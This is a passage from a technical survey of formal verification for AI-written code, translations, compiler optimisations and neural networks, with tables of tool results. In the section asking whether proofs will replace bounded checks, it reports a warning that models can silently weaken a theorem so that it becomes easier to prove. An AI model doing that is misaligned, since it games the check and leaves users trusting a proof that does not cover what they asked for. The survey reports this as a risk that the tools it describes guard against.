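- The model writes a small program that triggers the fault, and BMC-Agent compiles and runs it.
- A final audit, partly by fixed rules and partly by the model, judges whether the fault could occur on the real system, for example whether it depends on an impossible hardware state.

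Sun and colleagues tested BMC-Agent on VibeOS, an operating system of about 15,000 lines of C that its developer wrote with substantial help from language models. They analysed 600 functions, using Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 4.6 as the model. They checked for faults such as out-of-bounds access and overflow, and for whatever properties the contracts specified, but not for equivalence. The model also set the loop bounds and some of the properties separately for each function, so D, k and P all depended partly on the model.

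CBMC produced 3,670 raw counterexamples, which BMC-Agent merged into 785 groups. After filtering, 43 candidate bugs remained, and Sun and colleagues confirmed 21 of them by reading the source code. They did the same for FM-Agent, in which a language model writes the contracts and also reasons about whether the code meets them, without a solver:

| | BMC-Agent | FM-Agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Candidate bugs | 43 | 120 |
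| Confirmed | 21 (49%) | 20 (17%) |
| Functions with confirmed bugs | 13 | 20 |
| Numbers out of range | 13 | 11 |
| Memory and pointer errors | 7 | 2 |
| Broken promises to callers | 0 | 6 |
| Errors in handling data formats | 1 | 1 |

The two systems found about the same number of bugs, but BMC-Agent would have given a developer far fewer false reports to read. The bugs were mostly different, with only four functions in common. Only FM-Agent found bugs such as a sound driver that reports success after part of the playback has failed. That bug causes no memory error or overflow, so a solver can find it only if the contract covers it. BMC-Agent found more memory errors, including one where the code that loads programs writes outside the memory reserved for them. Because of the small overlap, both systems probably missed other bugs. The experiment measured the number of bugs found, not the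 share of functions proved, so it doesn't show how much of VibeOS is free of bugs.

The 600 functions took 14.1 hours of running time, or about 85 seconds each. Sun and colleagues estimate that the model cost about $90, or 15 cents per function, but they logged the cost of only 43% of the calls and extrapolated from those.

They also switched off parts of the system on 47 of the functions, which contained 11 of the confirmed bugs:

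| Configuration | Candidates | Confirmed bugs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full system | 26 | 11 |
| Without running the faults | 18 | 7 |
| Without the final audit | 11 | 1 |
| Same checker settings for every function | 6 | 2 |

Fewer candidates got through when the audit was removed, even though the audit is a filter. The audit also tells the model which contracts need repair, and without that information the system misses most of the bugs. However, the comparison favours the full system because it counts only bugs that the full system had already found.

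Results on code written by people suggest that what BMC-Agent adds to CBMC helps on larger tasks. On 27 small tasks from an Amazon library, BMC-Agent and CBMC alone both proved 18 of 20 safe programs safe and found all seven bugs. On 29 much larger tasks from Linux drivers, each with a known fault, CBMC alone found 10 faults and BMC-Agent found 18. Sun and colleagues also submitted 42 fixes to Linux based on the tool's findings. The maintainers have merged 14, which is better evidence that the faults are real than the researchers' own review. The researchers also confirmed seven defects in a C compiler of about 50,000 lines that Claude wrote in Rust.

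### Comparing versions with partial contracts

Contracts can also make equivalence checks smaller when an older version of the program exists. A caller may not use everything a function returns, so the contract needs to describe only the part the caller depends on. Charalambous, Menezes and colleagues (2026), in *Partial Contracts Suffice*, give the example of a function `shrink` that trims a box. The old version forgets to reduce the height, and the new one fixes this:

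```c
/* old */
o->w = b->w - 2;
o->h = b->h;

/* new */
o->w = b->w - 2;
o->h = b->h - 2;
```

A check for full equivalence reports the fix as a difference. But if the caller uses only the width, a contract can specify that the new width is the old width minus 2 and leave the height unconstrained. The checker replaces the old version with this contract, runs the new version's real code, and compares only the widths.

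Let f₁(x) be the set of results the old function can return on input x, f₂(x) the same for the new function, and C(x) the set of results the contract allows. The proof needs two conditions for every x on which the old version runs safely:

Enforcement means that every result in f₁(x) is also in C(x). Sufficiency means that the caller sees no difference between any o in C(x) and any o₂ in f₂(x).

The first condition ensures that any result the old function returns is in C(x). The second condition covers everything in C(x), so replacing the old function's result with the new one's makes no difference to the caller. A language model writes the contract, but the proof doesn't rely on the model, because the checker has to prove both conditions. The theorem covers only runs that finish, as with Godlin and Strichman's first rule.

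The contract method requires less than that rule, which requires the two functions to agree completely. But a vague contract can cause false alarms, because the solver may again choose results that the old function never returns.

Charalambous and colleagues tried the method on 272 pairs of C programs from EqBench, a benchmark for equivalence checkers. Language models wrote only the contracts, so the experiment says nothing about how often AI-written programs are wrong. The checker, ESBMC, used k-induction with no fixed bound and a limit of five minutes per query. They first ran it without contracts, and then used contracts on the pairs it had left undecided:

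| | Decided | Correct | False alarms | Missed differences |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Without contracts | 70 | 56 | 14 | 0 |
| With contracts from Opus 4.8 | 105 | 65 | 40 | 0 |
| With contracts from Kimi K2.6 | 106 | 67 | 39 | 0 |
| With contracts from Qwen3.6-27B | 102 | 63 | 38 | 1 |

Even with contracts, more than 60% of the pairs remained undecided. The method missed one difference because it does not cover termination, and the two versions agree on every input where the old one finishes. Some of the false alarms were errors in the benchmark. Charalambous and colleagues found nine pairs that EqBench labels as equivalent although they differ. BIRD similarly contains faulty reference queries.

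The contracts themselves helped less than the rise from 70 to about 105 decisions suggests. With Opus 4.8, they led to 35 new verdicts, of which 26 were false alarms. The other nine correctly identified differences between the programs, as did all the correct new verdicts with the other two models. The contracts therefore did not prove any additional pairs equivalent on this benchmark.

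## Bounded checks and unbounded proofs on the same programs

A language model can also write a whole proof instead of just a contract, which removes the limit on loop iterations. In autumn 2026, two research groups ran proof-writing systems and bounded checkers on the same programs.

In the larger comparison, which appeared in November, Kim and colleagues had OpenAI's gpt-6-sol translate 519 C programs into Rust. They checked every translation with their own tool, R2C2, and with two earlier tools, VERT and RustAssure.

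### Three ways to check a translation

R2C2 uses two AI agents. The first matches the arguments of the C function with those of the Rust function. A fixed procedure then writes most of a Rocq proof. The second agent must prove the one remaining claim, that the Rust function refines the C function when both start from the same data, and Rocq's kernel checks the result. This agent can edit only its own proof files, so it cannot make its task easier by weakening the theorem.

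Loops need the most thought, because the agent has to find a relation between the two programs' loops, like the one in Necula's validator. In the C version of the duplicate function, the loop compares the numbers at positions i and i − 1, while the Rust version moves a two-element window along the list. The relation is that the two sorted lists are equal and the window starts at position i − 1. The proof method also covers runs that never end.

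If the agent decides the claim is false, it proposes an input as a counterexample. R2C2 runs both programs on that input, running the C program in an interpreter that detects undefined behaviour. If the input doesn't show a violation, the agent has to try again.

VERT (Yang, Takashima and colleagues, 2024) needs a reference in Rust. To get one, it compiles the C program to WebAssembly, a low-level language that web browsers can run, and translates the result into Rust by fixed rules. This version is hard for people to read, but a checker can compare it with the language model's translation. VERT first tries random inputs and then runs Kani, for up to 120 seconds each. Kim and colleagues set Kani to unroll each loop up to 14 times, without unwinding assertions at this stage.

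VERT also has a full check, in which Kani must show that no execution exceeds the bound. When Yang and colleagues had Claude 2 translate 520 C programs, 193 translations passed the bounded check, but only 15 passed the full one. Of the programs that Kani failed to verify, 86% loop over their input. Yang and colleagues tried to write unbounded proofs by hand for five that had timed out, using Verus, another verifier for Rust, and succeeded with three. One 15-line function that reads a number from text needed 92 lines of specification and proof. They judged such manual work incompatible with an automatic tool; R2C2 gives it to an agent.

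*RustAssure* (Bai and Palit, 2025) uses symbolic execution to record each function's result as a formula, such as cp + 40. It represents each formula as a graph and counts the edits needed to turn one graph into the other. If no edits are needed, the functions have returned the same formula. This is simpler than using a solver, but formulas that are always equal, such as x + x and 2 · x, can have different graphs. A difference therefore doesn't prove a fault, and RustAssure doesn't supply an input that shows one.

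The method can still find real mistakes. A C function that decodes UTF-8, the standard text encoding, stores the first byte of the input when the encoding is invalid. For the bytes C2 41 it stores C2, but a model's translation stored 02 because the model had omitted one assignment. The library's own tests check only the return value in this case, so they would not detect the error.

### Results on 519 translations

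| | R2C2 | VERT | RustAssure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Proved, or passed within limits | 486 | 158 | 147 |
| Counterexample or difference | 26 | 132 | 74 |
| No result | 7 | 229 | 298 |

R2C2 failed only on programs with features it does not support, such as records that contain pointers to records of the same kind. VERT and RustAssure had no result for about half of the translations, partly because of timeouts and code that would not compile or run in their test setup.

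VERT reported counterexamples for 120 translations that R2C2 had proved correct. Kim and colleagues traced all of them to faults in the check:

- In 65 cases, VERT supplied inputs that no correct caller would, such as an array together with an unrelated length.
- In 32 cases, it required equal results where the C program had undefined behaviour and the Rust program panicked.
- In 23 cases, its preparation of the code changed what the program did, for example by replacing 64-bit floating-point numbers with 32-bit ones.

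The certificate's input class D is too wide in the first group, and its property P is too strict in the second. In the third group, VERT checked a different program. The loop bound caused none of the 120 alarms, so an unbounded check with the same harness could have raised them too.

VERT's passes were much more reliable than its counterexamples. R2C2 proved 152 of the 158 translations that VERT passed, and Kim and colleagues found no fault in the other six. RustAssure's passes were similarly reliable, with R2C2 proving 142 of 147. But RustAssure also reported differences for 68 translations that R2C2 proved, sometimes because it had matched the wrong arguments and sometimes because it had run out of time and compared incomplete graphs.

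The three tools had different amounts of time. VERT stopped after at most four minutes of checking, whereas R2C2 took 23 minutes on average and almost six hours in the longest case. More time might have turned some of VERT's 229 failures into results. But RustAssure had up to three hours per function and still had the most failures.

### A string of four billion characters

R2C2 found three translations that do not refine their C originals. One of the C programs turns a string of digits into an array of numbers:

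```c
int n = strlen(s);
int arr[n + 1];
for (int i = 1; i <= n; i++)
    arr[i] = s[i - 1] - '0';
```

The Rust translation looks equivalent:

```rust
let n = s.len() as i32;
let mut arr = vec![0_i32; (n + 1) as usize];
for (i, ch) in s.chars().enumerate() {
    arr[i + 1] = ch as i32 - '0' as i32;
}
```

Suppose the string has 2³² + 3 characters. Both programs store the length n in a 32-bit number, which keeps only the lowest 32 bits, so n is 3. Both create an array of four elements, with positions 0 to 3. The C loop counts up to n, so it copies three characters and stops. The Rust loop goes through the whole string, so it fills positions 1 to 3 and then panics when it tries to put the fourth character in position 4, which doesn't exist.

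The two loops agree on every string of up to about two billion characters. For lengths between roughly two and four billion, n is negative or n + 1 overflows, so the C program has undefined behaviour and the translation may do anything. Real differences start at about four billion (2³²) characters.

Neither bounded tool produced such a string. VERT checks at most 14 loop iterations, and finding this string's length takes more than four billion. RustAssure ran with arrays of 100 elements. VERT reported a counterexample for this translation, but with an invalid input, and RustAssure reported only that the formulas differed. A proof has to show that the two loops run the same number of times. That requires n to equal the string's length, which is false for strings this long.

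Few users will ever pass in a four-gigabyte string of digits. If one does, the C program silently ignores everything after the third character, while the translation panics. Many people would prefer the panic, and it is a fault only because the translation is supposed to do what the C program does.

The other two translations are incorrect because they panic when memory runs out, whereas the C versions get a null pointer from the allocator and can continue. Kim and colleagues point out that some users would accept this, since Rust programs normally allocate memory that way.

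gpt-6-sol made so few mistakes that matter on these programs that the experiment provides little evidence of how many faults a bound of 14 misses. A weaker translator or harder programs would test that better.

### Limits of the R2C2 proofs

Of R2C2's 26 counterexamples, 23 were false. In each case, as in the earlier `sum + 1` example, the compiler had turned undefined behaviour in C into defined behaviour in LLVM IR. Signed overflow caused 20 of these, and reading past the end of a row in a two-dimensional array caused the other three. VERT and RustAssure each passed five of the 23, but only because they never tested extreme values such as 2,147,483,647.

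A false counterexample also leaves the translation unproved. Reviewing it shows that this particular input is harmless, but not whether the translation is correct on all other inputs.

People chose each program's input restrictions by hand from a short list. For example, a restriction may require an integer to be positive or a string to consist of decimal digits. If someone chooses "decimal digits" for a function that will also receive "12a", the proof is valid but does not cover that call. These restrictions form D in the certificate.

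R2C2 also replaces LLVM's undef values with poison in the C program and with zero or null in the Rust program. Both replacements can make refinement easier to prove. Kim and colleagues inspected the affected programs and found that the replacements had not changed any result, but a user would have to trust that they are equally harmless in other programs.

The programs are short, with 13.3 lines on average and 154 at most. Nearly all of them are self-contained algorithms on numbers, arrays and strings. The largest test was the reference implementation of QOI, an image format, which has 312 lines of C. R2C2 proved that the translations of its functions for reading and writing image files were equivalent to the originals. The proofs took 12.6 and 7.0 hours. They require both programs to make the same sequence of file operations, so a translation that reads a file in one call would fail if the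 original reads the same data in several calls.

### Trivet and Alive2 on LLVM optimisations

The other comparison, from September 2026, concerns changes that LLVM's optimiser makes to code. Liao and colleagues collected 74 correct and 74 incorrect changes and gave their tool Trivet up to two hours for each. Trivet proved all the correct changes and refuted all but one of the incorrect ones.

Trivet searches for a proof of refinement and a counterexample at the same time. For the proof, a fixed procedure lists every condition that could cause undefined behaviour or poison. It settles the cases where the definition of refinement already permits whatever the new code does, and leaves the rest for GPT-5.5 to prove. For the counterexample, GPT-5.5 only has to supply concrete values, which Trivet turns into a proof that refinement fails. Lean checks both kinds of proof.

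One of the correct changes shows why this can succeed where a solver does not. For unsigned x and y, the optimiser replaces

> (x / y) · y ≤ x

with `true`. Division rounds down, so multiplying back gives x minus the remainder, which is never more than x. If y is 0, the original has undefined behaviour and any result is allowed. A person can follow this argument at once, but Alive2's solver sees only the circuits for a 32-bit division and a 32-bit multiplication. It had not finished after two hours. Trivet needed 339 seconds.

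This code has no loops, so Alive2's weakness here is solving time, not the bound.

Liao and colleagues could run Alive2 on only 60 of the 148 changes, the ones with neither loops nor variable widths:

| | Alive2 decided | Trivet decided | Alive2, typical time | Trivet, typical time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 15 correct, easy for Alive2 | 15 | 15 | under 1 second | 463 seconds |
| 15 correct, hard for Alive2 | 5 | 15 | 941 seconds | 492 seconds |
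| 30 incorrect | 29 | 30 | 0.1 seconds | 46 seconds |

Exact times in the table are medians over the cases that the tool decided. Liao and colleagues chose half of the changes because Alive2 could not decide them within its usual ten seconds, so the table doesn't show how often Alive2 fails on the optimisations that LLVM developers write. It does show that the two tools fail on different cases. Alive2 is hundreds of times faster on easy changes and on most incorrect ones, while Trivet's times vary much less.

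Another 60 changes don't specify the width of the numbers, so Alive2 would need a separate query for each width. A change involving two widths of up to 64 bits, one smaller than the other, would need 2,016 queries, and wider numbers would still be unchecked. Trivet proved all 30 of these changes that were correct, in 12 minutes on average, and refuted the 30 that were incorrect.

### Which loops Trivet can handle

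In the remaining 28 changes, the original consists of some preparation, a single loop without inner loops or branches, and an immediate return, and the new version has no loop. Trivet supports no other changes involving loops, so it can show that a formula may replace a loop but cannot compare two loops as R2C2 does. It also supports only integer operations, so it cannot check any loop that reads or writes an array.

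In one example, the original program divides n by a, rounds down, and then counts how many times it can subtract b from the result. The new version returns n / (a · b), rounded down. With n = 100, a = 3 and b = 4, the original starts from 33 and subtracts 4 eight times, while the new version computes 100 / 12, which also rounds down to 8.

With 64-bit numbers, the loop can run more than 10¹⁹ times, so unrolling cannot cover every iteration. The model instead finds the invariant q + ⌊x / b⌋ = ⌊n / (a · b)⌋, where q is the number of subtractions so far, x is what remains, and the brackets mean rounding down. Each subtraction raises q by one and lowers ⌊x / b⌋ by one. When x is less than b, the second term is zero, so q is the answer.

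Trivet proved all 14 correct loop changes and refuted 13 of the 14 incorrect ones. In the one it missed, the product x · n replaces a loop that adds x to a total n times. The change is wrong when n is 0 and x is poison, because the original loop never runs and the result is 0, while the product is poison. GPT-5.5 used up its five attempts without proposing these values.

This counterexample needs no loop iterations, so a bounded check should find it even with the smallest bound. Liao and colleagues did not run Alive2 on the loop changes, because it could not have proved the correct ones for every number of iterations, but that reason does not apply to the incorrect ones.

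### What a proof costs

| | Average time | Average cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| R2C2, proofs | 24.2 minutes | $3.05 |
| R2C2, counterexamples | 6.6 minutes | $0.31 |
| Trivet, proofs without loops | 11.6 minutes | $1.47 |
| Trivet, counterexamples without loops | 1.0 minute | $0.08 |
| Trivet, proofs with loops | 25.4 minutes | $2.93 |
| Trivet, counterexamples with loops | 2.4 minutes | $0.24 |

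These costs cover use of the models but not the researchers' work on the tools. The Trivet figures include only cases that GPT-5.5 could also solve without the prepared proof outline, so they may leave out some of the hardest cases.

A few difficult programs raise R2C2's averages. Over the 512 translations it decided, the median time was 13 minutes and the median cost was $1.09, but one program with three nested loops took 5.6 hours and cost $44.31. The number of lines in the compiled code predicted time and cost better than the number of loops.

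A model with a lower price per token does not always produce a cheaper proof. Kim and colleagues tried four models on 21 programs. On the seven hardest, gpt-6.1-sol cost $27 per program on average. The less capable gpt-6.1-terra has a lower price per token but cost $41 because it needed more attempts, and it failed to finish one program in six hours. The more capable gpt-6-astra was about 40 minutes faster than gpt-6.1-sol but cost $156.

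Having conventional software do the preparation saved more money than any choice of model. When Liao and colleagues had GPT-5.5 write complete Lean proofs for the changes without loops, the average cost rose from $1.47 to $13.23, and the model failed on 13 of the 60 correct changes.

### Will proofs replace bounded checks?

Kleppmann expects cheaper proofs to let people afford to verify far more software. Some evidence outside the two comparisons supports this. In *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs*, zoep (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a 7,800-line Rocq proof about a compiler in four days, when a comparable proof by hand had taken several months. The author had to point the model to each next step and sometimes explain the underlying idea. The author also warns that models can silently weaken a theorem to make it easier to prove. R2C2 and Trivet both guard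 against this by fixing the theorem in advance.

Proofs are becoming feasible for larger programs too. РБК-Украина's *Скрытые ошибки в ПО*, a news report, describes a project by Anthropic and the verification firm Theorem. Claude turned existing random tests for 123 open-source libraries into specifications, then proved that 239 entry points to these libraries do not crash under stated conditions. The work exposed a fault in an image decoder that appears only with about 64 megabytes of input. Like the four-billion-character string, that input is far larger than a bounded check usually covers.

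These proofs concern crashes, not equivalence. Metz notes in *Cyber Defence*, in an article on startups that hope to sell such proofs, that for most applications somebody would first have to write a fuller specification. Translations and optimisations already have a reference that serves as the specification, so equivalence is a favourable case for proofs, and the success rates of R2C2 and Trivet may not carry over to other properties.

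The argument for keeping bounded checks is that they find counterexamples faster. Alive2's median of a tenth of a second supports this for short pieces of integer code. Counterexamples also help the model that wrote the program. When Yang and colleagues let Claude 2 retry its C translations, 29 passed the bounded check without counterexamples in the prompt, and 193 passed with them.

But speed is of little use if the counterexamples are false, as VERT's were for all 120 translations that R2C2 had proved. Trying to prove a program correct can also be a good way to find its bugs. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's AI bug tests uncover previously undisclosed flaws* (2026) reports an experiment with 21 known bugs in four libraries, including SQLite. Claude Mythos 5 saw only the faulty version of the code and looked for inputs that would make it behave differently from the repaired version. When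 the researchers told it which rule each bug broke, it found all 21 by attempting informal proofs. Using symbolic execution instead, it spotted 13 while reading the code, but the symbolic execution engine confirmed only two. Without the hints, it found eight with informal proofs and none with symbolic execution. The experiment did not include bounded model checking or give the model a reference to compare against.

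For now the two methods work better together. A solver query takes a few seconds, costs almost nothing, and rejects many wrong changes while settling the easy correct ones. An agent can then spend time and a few dollars on the rest. A bounded pass is also a good sign that a proof will succeed, since R2C2 proved 152 of the 158 cases that had passed VERT's bounded check.

Both comparisons come from the developers of the tool that did best, and neither paper reports an independent repetition. Kim and colleagues came closest to one when they ran the older tools on their own translations. VERT passed 30% of these, compared with 37% of the C programs in its developers' own test, even though gpt-6-sol is a far stronger translator than Claude 2, which suggests that the checker had become the limiting factor. RustAssure found no difference in 28% of Kim and colleagues' translations. Bai and Palit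 had reported matching results for 72% of the functions that compiled, but they tested code from five libraries, so the choice of programs may explain part of the gap.

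## Neural networks, learned policies and discovered algorithms

Some learned programs have a reference, though a network that recognises pedestrians does not. Engineers often shrink a trained neural network to make it faster, and the original can then serve as the reference for the smaller one. When a network replaces a table that lists the right answer for every case, the table can serve as the reference. The networks in this section have no loops, so their checks usually limit the inputs. A control policy acts repeatedly, so its check usually limits the number of time steps. For a sorting routine found by search, the check limits the length of the list.

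### Two kinds of agreement between networks

A neural network computes its outputs in layers. Each unit multiplies the values from the previous layer by weights fixed by training, adds the products and a constant, and typically applies the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z). *Pruning* a network, which means removing some of its units or weights, nearly always changes its outputs slightly, so a check for exact equality would reject almost every pruned network.

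Teuber, Kern and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Differential Verification*, work with two looser definitions. Let f₁ be the reference network, f₂ the new one and X a set of inputs:

- The networks are *ε-equivalent* on X if ‖f₁(x) − f₂(x)‖ < ε for every x in X, so their outputs always differ by less than ε.
- They are *top-1 equivalent* on X if both give the highest score to the same class for every x in X.

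Neither definition implies the other. The scores (0.51, 0.49) and (0.49, 0.51) differ by only 0.02 but rank different classes first, while (9, 1) and (3, 1) rank the same class first but differ by 6. Errors can also add up under ε-equivalence. If an engineer prunes a network twice and each version is within ε of the one before, the last can differ from the original by almost 2ε.

### Splitting a ReLU unit into cases

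A solver can treat y = ReLU(z) as a choice between two cases:

> (z ≥ 0 and y = z) or (z < 0 and y = 0)

Within each case the unit is linear, which makes it easy to handle. Consider these two small networks:

> f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(−x)
>
> g(x) = ReLU(x)

If x ≥ 0, then ReLU(−x) is 0, so both networks return x. If x < 0, then f returns 0 − (−x) = x while g returns 0. The two agree exactly on [0, 1], but on [−1, 1] their difference reaches a maximum of 1 at x = −1. A check on [0, 1] would pass for any positive ε but would not cover negative inputs.

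The check on [0, 1] is also easier because the sign of every unit's input is known in advance. On [−1, 1] the signs vary, so the solver has to consider both signs for each such unit. With n such units there are up to 2ⁿ combinations, so larger input regions generally take longer to check. *Geometric Path Enumeration for Equivalence Verification of Neural Networks* (2021) proves that checking ε-equivalence is coNP-complete, like comparing two loop-free circuits. Teuber and colleagues proved the same for top-1 equivalence.

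### Tracking the difference between two networks

Verifiers avoid many of these case splits by computing bounds on each unit's value. But bounding the two networks separately loses information. Suppose a unit receives an input x between 0 and 1, and its weight is 2 in the reference and 1.9 in the pruned network. The results lie between 0 and 2 and between 0 and 1.9, so the bounds alone allow a difference of 2. The actual difference is 0.1x, which is at most 0.1.

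*ReluDiff* (2020) was an early tool that tracks the difference itself from layer to layer. VeryDiff, the tool by Teuber and colleagues, does this with more precise bounds. If a unit has inputs x₁ and x₂ in the two networks and weights w₁ and w₂, then

> w₁x₁ − w₂x₂ = w₁(x₁ − x₂) + (w₁ − w₂)x₂

The first term carries forward the difference from earlier layers, and the second adds the effect of the changed weight. Applying ReLU to both results never increases their difference. *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs* (2026) illustrates the method on two identical copies of a network. The tracked difference stays at exactly 0, which proves the copies equivalent, whereas computing a separate range for each copy cannot rule out a difference.

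When the bound on the difference is too large to prove ε-equivalence, VeryDiff splits the input region in half and checks each half. Teuber and colleagues compared it with α,β-CROWN, a leading verifier for single networks, which they applied to both networks joined into one. The aircraft networks have five inputs and 50 units per layer. The network that reads handwritten digits has 784 inputs, one per pixel, and two hidden layers of 100 units. Each query had a limit of two minutes:

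| | Queries | Proved | Refuted | Undecided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Aircraft, VeryDiff | 306 | 150 | 153 | 3 |
| Aircraft, α,β-CROWN | 306 | 121 | 150 | 35 |
| Digits, VeryDiff | 701 | 352 | 62 | 287 |
| Digits, α,β-CROWN | 701 | 175 | 110 | 416 |

VeryDiff decided 99% of the aircraft queries and 59% of the digit queries. Teuber and colleagues left out every query where the networks differed too much at the centre of the input region, so the table understates how often the pruned networks disagree with their references.

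Each digit region is tiny and surrounds one of 100 sample images. Either every pixel value may change by at most 3 to 6, or 15 to 24 chosen pixels may take any value. The proofs don't cover images outside these regions. They also may not hold exactly for the network as it runs, because computers round the results of arithmetic. According to Teuber and colleagues, no available equivalence verifier has a sound argument that covers these rounding errors.

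### Agreement where the reference is confident

Tracking differences between two networks does not help prove top-1 equivalence. On 1,199 digit-classification queries, VeryDiff proved 885 with tracking and 895 without it. If each class's score differs by at most d between the two networks, the top class can differ only where its lead over another class is 2d or less. Almost any large region contains inputs where two classes are nearly tied, and even a small d cannot prove that the networks agree on those inputs.

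Teuber and colleagues therefore require the same top class only where the reference's confidence is at least a threshold δ. Classifiers usually compute confidence with the softmax function, which turns scores into positive numbers that add up to 1. At a confidence of δ, the top score is at least ln(δ / (1 − δ)) above every other score, or about 2.2 for δ = 0.9, so small differences in the scores don't change the top class.

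They tested this on networks that classify particle jets, with two to four hidden layers of 20 to 80 units. CERN's Large Hadron Collider could use such networks to sort events in real time, but the networks have to be small. The input regions extended up to three standard deviations from the average input, much further than the digit regions. VeryDiff found counterexamples for 1,427 of 1,600 queries, proved 77 and left 96 undecided. Many of the counterexamples are unsurprising, because pruning had reduced the accuracy of some networks from about 75% to below 50%.

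This property excludes every input on which the reference's confidence is below the threshold δ, so what a proof covers depends heavily on δ. At δ = 0.9999999, the highest threshold in the experiment, a proof may cover few inputs or none.

*Encrypted Neural Networks without Overflows* (2026) extends VeryDiff to compare a network with a version that uses polynomial activation functions so that it can run on encrypted data. *Verify Implementation Equivalence of Large Models* (2026) represents two implementations of a large model as graphs of operations and uses rewrite rules to show that parts of them compute the same thing. This method suits a model whose code has changed but whose weights have not. It would not show that a pruned model is close to the original.

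### Collision avoidance: a network against a table

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. From the positions, headings and speeds of two aircraft, it picks one of five advisories: clear of conflict, weak left, weak right, strong left or strong right. Its designers computed the best advisory for each point on a grid of situations and stored the results in tables. Each possible previous advisory has its own table, which covers nearly 90 million situations, according to *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (Boniol, Brunel and colleagues, 2026). The tables take up gigabytes, which is too much for typical onboard equipment.

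Researchers therefore trained 45 small networks to imitate an early version of the tables, each with six hidden layers of 50 units. Together they take up less than 3 megabytes. Since the grid is finite, anyone can compare a network with the table at every point. Boniol and colleagues did this for five of the networks:

| Situations in the table | Agreement with the table |
| --- | --- |
| Clear of conflict | 92% to 99% |
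| Turn needed | 57% to 70% |

A single average would hide this gap. If nine in ten situations were clear of conflict, for example, 98% agreement on those and 60% on the rest would average 94%. The agreement figures also do not show how many of the errors are dangerous, because they treat turning left weakly instead of strongly as the same kind of error as turning in the wrong direction.

One remedy is a *Safety Net*, which combines a network with a list of its mistakes. The system looks up each situation in the list and runs the network only if there is no entry. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) built such systems for two simplified versions of the collision-avoidance tables. They ran each network on every grid point and stored the correct advisory wherever the network was wrong. The networks were right on at least 97% of the points. The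 combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the table for horizontal manoeuvres and more than ten times smaller than the table for vertical ones. The real systems have up to 10,000 times as many situations, so the savings may not carry over.

Aircraft also fly between grid points. If the system rounds each measurement to the nearest grid point before using the network, the check covers every case. If it doesn't, the network may give a different advisory from the one at any nearby grid point. An earlier Safety Net study addressed this by proving agreement on 304,000 boxes that leave no gaps between points. However, it covered less of the table than the point check because it used fixed speeds and a single value of the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation.

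Boniol and colleagues compress the tables into *binary decision diagrams* instead of using a network. These diagrams find the advisory through a series of yes-or-no tests on the bits of the input and store identical branches only once. A better order of tests reduced one table's diagram from 902,180 nodes to 483,638. The diagrams give the same advisory as the tables at every grid point, so they need no ε or list of mistakes.

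The 45 networks remain a standard test for verifiers, and *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026) still includes them. Several tools in the competition verify many of the properties within a few seconds. ε-equivalence can speed up such checks. If a smaller network's outputs are within ε of the original's and satisfy a property with a margin of at least ε, the original satisfies the property too. *Approximate Bisimulation Relations for Neural Networks* (2022) applied this to 27 of the collision-avoidance networks, using replacements with two hidden layers of ten units. The results for nine networks were inconclusive, because the smaller network violated the property but the original might not.

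Most of these checks concern a single decision, but Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined what happens when an aircraft keeps following the networks' advice. They rounded the possible states to a grid and searched backwards from collisions. Even assuming perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory and an intruder that flies straight, they found that the networks can lead to a collision.

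### Checking a policy for T steps

A *control policy* is a program that repeatedly chooses an action based on the current state, as the collision-avoidance networks do. To check its behaviour over time, a verifier needs an environment model that predicts the next state. Let π be the policy, f the model and S₀ the set of starting states. The solver searches for a sequence of states with

> s₀ ∈ S₀ and sₜ₊₁ = f(sₜ, π(sₜ)) for t = 0, …, T − 1

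in which at least one state is bad, for example because two aircraft collide. If there is none, the policy is safe for T steps in the model.

A policy that passes a check of its first T steps may still fail at step T + 1. Suppose a controller should keep a pole within 3 degrees of upright, but the pole's lean grows by 10% at every step. If the lean starts at 1 degree, it reaches 2.6 degrees after ten steps, so a check with T = 10 passes. The lean exceeds the limit at step 12. To cover all later steps, the verifier needs an invariant, which here is a set of safe states that includes every starting state and that the policy never leaves.

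Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, used a related argument for a simple version of the video game Pong, in which the policy moves a paddle along the bottom of the screen to stop a bouncing ball from falling out. The screen is 20 units high, and the ball moves up or down by at least one unit per step. They checked that every ball starting in the top half of the screen returns there within 40 steps. A missed ball ends the game and never returns, so the policy cannot have missed. Each return is a new start in the top half, so the 40-step check applies again and proves that the policy never loses.

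### Decision trees that imitate a network

The policy in this proof was a *decision tree*, which chooses an action through a series of tests such as "is the ball more than 3 units to the left of the paddle?". A tree is easier to check than a network because each path through it corresponds to a simple region of states with a single action. The Pong tree has 31 nodes, so the solver has only 16 regions to consider at each step. A network with 300 ReLU units can have up to 2³⁰⁰ combinations of active and inactive units.

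Good trees are hard to train directly, so Bastani and colleagues wrote VIPER, which trains a tree to imitate a network:

1. VIPER runs the current policy, at first the network itself, and records the states it reaches.
2. It records which action the network would choose in each of these states.
3. It trains a new tree on all the data so far, giving more weight to states where a wrong action would cost the most.
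4. It repeats these steps with the new tree, and finally keeps the tree that performs best.

The weighting in step 3 makes the trees smaller. On Atari Pong, VIPER's tree needed 769 nodes to play perfectly, while the tree from an older method that weights all mistakes equally needed 7,967.

The tree for the simple game had also played perfectly in tests, but the solver found a counterexample. When the ball starts near the edge of the screen, the paddle can move back and forth and miss it. Bastani and colleagues found two repairs. One adds a test to the tree that selects a safer action, and the other makes the paddle one unit longer. With either repair, the solver proved in under five seconds that the policy never loses.

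The original network handled this counterexample correctly, so the tree was not equivalent to it. The proof therefore covers only the repaired tree, not the network. Bastani and colleagues note that the network might fail in other situations.

They had less success with *cart-pole*, a standard task in which a moving cart balances a pole. A tree with three nodes was enough for the task, and the solver took 1.5 seconds to prove that the pole stays up for the first ten steps. That proof assumes that the pole starts close to upright, and it uses a simplified linear model of the physics. For a second version of the task, they based the proof on a quantity similar to energy that decreases until the pole is upright. This proof has no time limit, but it covers only states very close to upright and still relies on an approximation of the physics.

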